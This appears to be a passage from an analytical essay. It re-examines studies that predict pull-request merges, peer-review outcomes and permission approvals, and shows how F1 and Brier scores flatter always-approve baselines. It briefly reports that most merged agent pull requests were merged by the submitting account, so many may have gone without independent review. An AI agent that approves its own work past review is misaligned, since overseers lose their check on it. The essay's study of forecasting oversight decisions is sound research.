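Maintainers accept most pull requests in many projects, which can make a predictor look excellent. Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, tried to predict whether maintainers would merge pull requests written by people and by coding agents. They used only information available at submission, such as description length, the number of files changed and the project's popularity, and excluded reviewers' comments, test results and later revisions.

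The paper's main result is that several models had an *F1 score* above 0.95. F1 combines *precision*, the share of predicted acceptances that were correct, with *recall*, the share of actual acceptances that the model predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose maintainers accept a share a of all pull requests. A rule that always predicts acceptance has a precision of a and a recall of 1, so its score is

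F1 = 2a ÷ (1 + a)

Always predicting approval has an F1 score of 0.95 when the approval rate, a, is about 0.91. The score would be 0.964 at the 93% approval rate that Anthropic first reported for permission prompts, and 0.985 at the 97% in its later figures. In the data that Pansuriya and colleagues used, maintainers accepted 91.8% of pull requests, so always predicting acceptance has an F1 of 0.957. The paper includes this rule as a baseline. Its best model, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), scored 0.958.

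The published precision and recall let us calculate how each predictor would classify 1,000 pull requests, of which maintainers reject 82.

| Predictor | Accuracy | F1 | AUC | Rejections it predicts | Acceptances it wrongly predicts as rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 92.0% | 0.958 | 0.676 | about 4 | about 2 |
| Always "accept" | 91.8% | 0.957 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | 77.2% | 0.866 | 0.617 | about 31 | about 177 |
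| Rule based on description length and number of files | 65.0% | 0.783 | 0.500 | about 18 | about 286 |

The random forest is right about two more pull requests per 1,000 than a rule that always predicts acceptance, and it misses 78 of the 82 rejections. Logistic regression has a much worse F1 for acceptances but correctly predicts 31 of the rejections. Its F1 for rejections would be about 0.22, compared with about 0.08 for the random forest, so anyone interested in predicting objections would rank the two models in the opposite order.

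The random forest's AUC of 0.676 is better evidence that outcomes are partly predictable at submission. The model may have achieved some of this by recognising projects that accept nearly everything. The test sets had the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset, but the researchers did not keep projects separate between training and test sets, so a project's popularity and main programming language could help a model identify it. The most important features were the lengths of the description and the title.

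Pansuriya and colleagues also ran the models on equal numbers of human and agent pull requests. The random forest's AUC fell to 0.609. Logistic regression appeared to improve greatly, with an accuracy of 87.3% and an F1 of 0.932, but both models must have missed nearly all the rejections. A model that never correctly predicts a rejection has an F1 of 2A ÷ (1 + A), where A is its accuracy, and an accuracy of 87.3% gives 0.932. The random forest's figures fit the same formula.

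Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, studied 40,214 pull requests from the same collection and obtained much higher AUCs, 0.878 for human work and 0.960 for agents' work. They also report Brier scores, which few studies do, of 0.119 for human work and 0.073 for agents' work. Rare rejections could explain these low scores, which the researchers take as a sign of good calibration. Always forecasting the average merge rate would score 0.119 if maintainers merged 86% of the human pull requests, and 0.073 if they merged 92% of the agents'. The paper does not give the merge rates.

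These models also used information from after submission, including the reviewers' comments. The most influential group of features described the submitter and accounted for 69% of the explanatory power for human pull requests and 76% for agents'. It included whether the account that submitted the work also merged or closed it. When the same account did both, the odds of a merge were about 219 times as high for human work and 5,419 times as high for agents' work. This part of the result suits the paper's purpose of explaining merges, but it isn't a forecast, because at submission nobody knows for certain who will make the decision.

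Among merged agent pull requests, 77.5% were merged by the account that submitted them, so many may have had no independent reviewer. A forecasting test that included these merges would mix predictions of reviewers' decisions with predictions of what happens without review.

### Authors' forecasts of peer review

The studies of permissions and pull requests all used outside predictors. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022), the forecasters were the people whose work was under review. Shortly after the deadline for the 2021 NeurIPS conference, the researchers asked authors to estimate the probability that the committee would accept each of their papers. They noted in the question that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. The median of the 9,907 forecasts was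 70%, while the conference accepted 25.8% of papers.

A forecaster who said 70% for every paper would have a Brier score of

0.258 × (1 − 0.70)² + 0.742 × 0.70² = 0.387

Always predicting the actual acceptance rate of 25.8% would give a Brier score of 0.191 (0.258 × 0.742). Authors didn't know that rate in advance, but one who repeated the 21% stated in the question would have scored 0.194. Even answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

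The authors did worse than all of these. After adjusting for seniority and region, Rastogi and colleagues report average Brier scores of 0.40 for men and 0.44 for women. The authors did worse than the constant 70% forecast because their forecasts varied from paper to paper in ways that had little to do with the decisions, which added error. Forecasts of up to 35% matched the acceptance rates fairly well. Above 35%, where most of the forecasts were, a higher forecast did not mean a better chance of acceptance.

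Better forecasts were possible, but pairs of committees at the same conference disagreed on 23% of papers, so the lowest Brier score anyone could expect was about 0.12. Authors invited to review for the conference were better calibrated than the others, but still overconfident.

The authors knew more about their papers than these scores suggest. Those with several submissions also ranked them by scientific contribution. When the committee accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher about two-thirds of the time. This ranking was by quality rather than chance of acceptance, but the two orderings agreed in 93% of responses. Comparing papers by the same author removes differences in optimism between authors, which would otherwise hide some of this knowledge. An agent could similarly give percentages that are far too high but still judge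 reasonably well which of its own actions is more likely to pass.

*FirstPass*, by Singh, Luitel and colleagues, shows how much the training method can affect a result. They trained a small language model on 3,668 exchanges between authors and reviewers at the journal *Nature Communications*. One of the model's tasks was to predict whether a paper would need a standard or an extended series of revisions, which is a different question from whether the journal would accept it.

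One version of the model was also trained to reproduce the material it was given to read. It was right 62.0% of the time, less often than a rule that always predicts the more common outcome. The other version was trained only on its answers and was right 80.5% of the time. If the researchers had tried only the first version, they might have concluded that the length of the revision process was unpredictable.

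The better version also had an F1 of 0.782 when averaged over the two outcomes. Always predicting the same outcome would score below 0.5 on this measure, because its F1 for the other outcome is zero. The model must therefore have recognised a good number of both kinds of case. For the pull requests, always predicting acceptance would score 0.48 on the same measure, far below 0.957.

### The results on one scale

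Among the studies of approvals, only the study of NeurIPS authors and Yoshioka and colleagues' study of merged pull requests report a proper score for probabilities. For some of the others, Brier skill can be estimated from the yes-or-no predictions by replacing each "yes" or "no" with the approval rate among the cases that received that prediction, as with Finley's tornado forecasts. The baseline in this table uses the study's overall approval rate as the predicted probability for every case.

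| Forecaster | Approval rate | Estimated skill |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: full predictor | 69% | 0.45 |
| Wu and colleagues: collaborative filter alone | 69% | 0.40 |
| Wu and colleagues: no past decisions | 69% | 0.11 |
| Groschupp and colleagues: GPT-4o with the user's statement | 44% | 0.15 |
| Groschupp and colleagues: GPT-4o without it | 44% | 0.10 |
| Pansuriya and colleagues: random forest | 92% | 0.02 |
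| Rastogi and colleagues: authors' stated probabilities | 26% | −1.1 to −1.3 |

The estimates are rough. The models' own probabilities might have scored better, because a plain "yes" or "no" doesn't show how confident a model was. But the conversion corrects each model's calibration using the same cases it scores, while the authors' forecasts got no such correction. The Android study isn't in the table because its results are medians across people.

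Most of the skill of the top forecasters in the table comes from records of past decisions. The collaborative filter, which can't interpret requests, achieves nearly nine-tenths of the full predictor's skill. The two forecasters that had no record of a user's decisions and no statement of their preferences have a skill of only about 0.1. The overall approval rate is a weak baseline, and all the positive figures would probably be lower if measured against each person's usual answer or the usual answer to each request.

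Most of the forecasters also differ from an agent that anticipates its own review. Researchers built the classifiers and the collaborative filter specifically to predict decisions and trained them on thousands of decisions. Wu and colleagues intend their predictor to run outside the agent, which would have no direct access to it, so its accuracy is little evidence of what the agent itself could predict. GPT-4o is a general model of the kind that agents use, but it was making decisions about somebody else's requests, not forecasting them. Only the NeurIPS authors forecast reviews of their own work, and they did far worse than a constant forecast would have.

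Researchers could run a more direct test using the participants' decisions that Wu and colleagues have published. They could ask an agent to carry out the same tasks and state the probability that each user would grant each request, then compare its Brier score with the collaborative filter's, giving both the same past decisions. Because a newer model may have seen the published decisions in training, the researchers would also need to collect some new ones.
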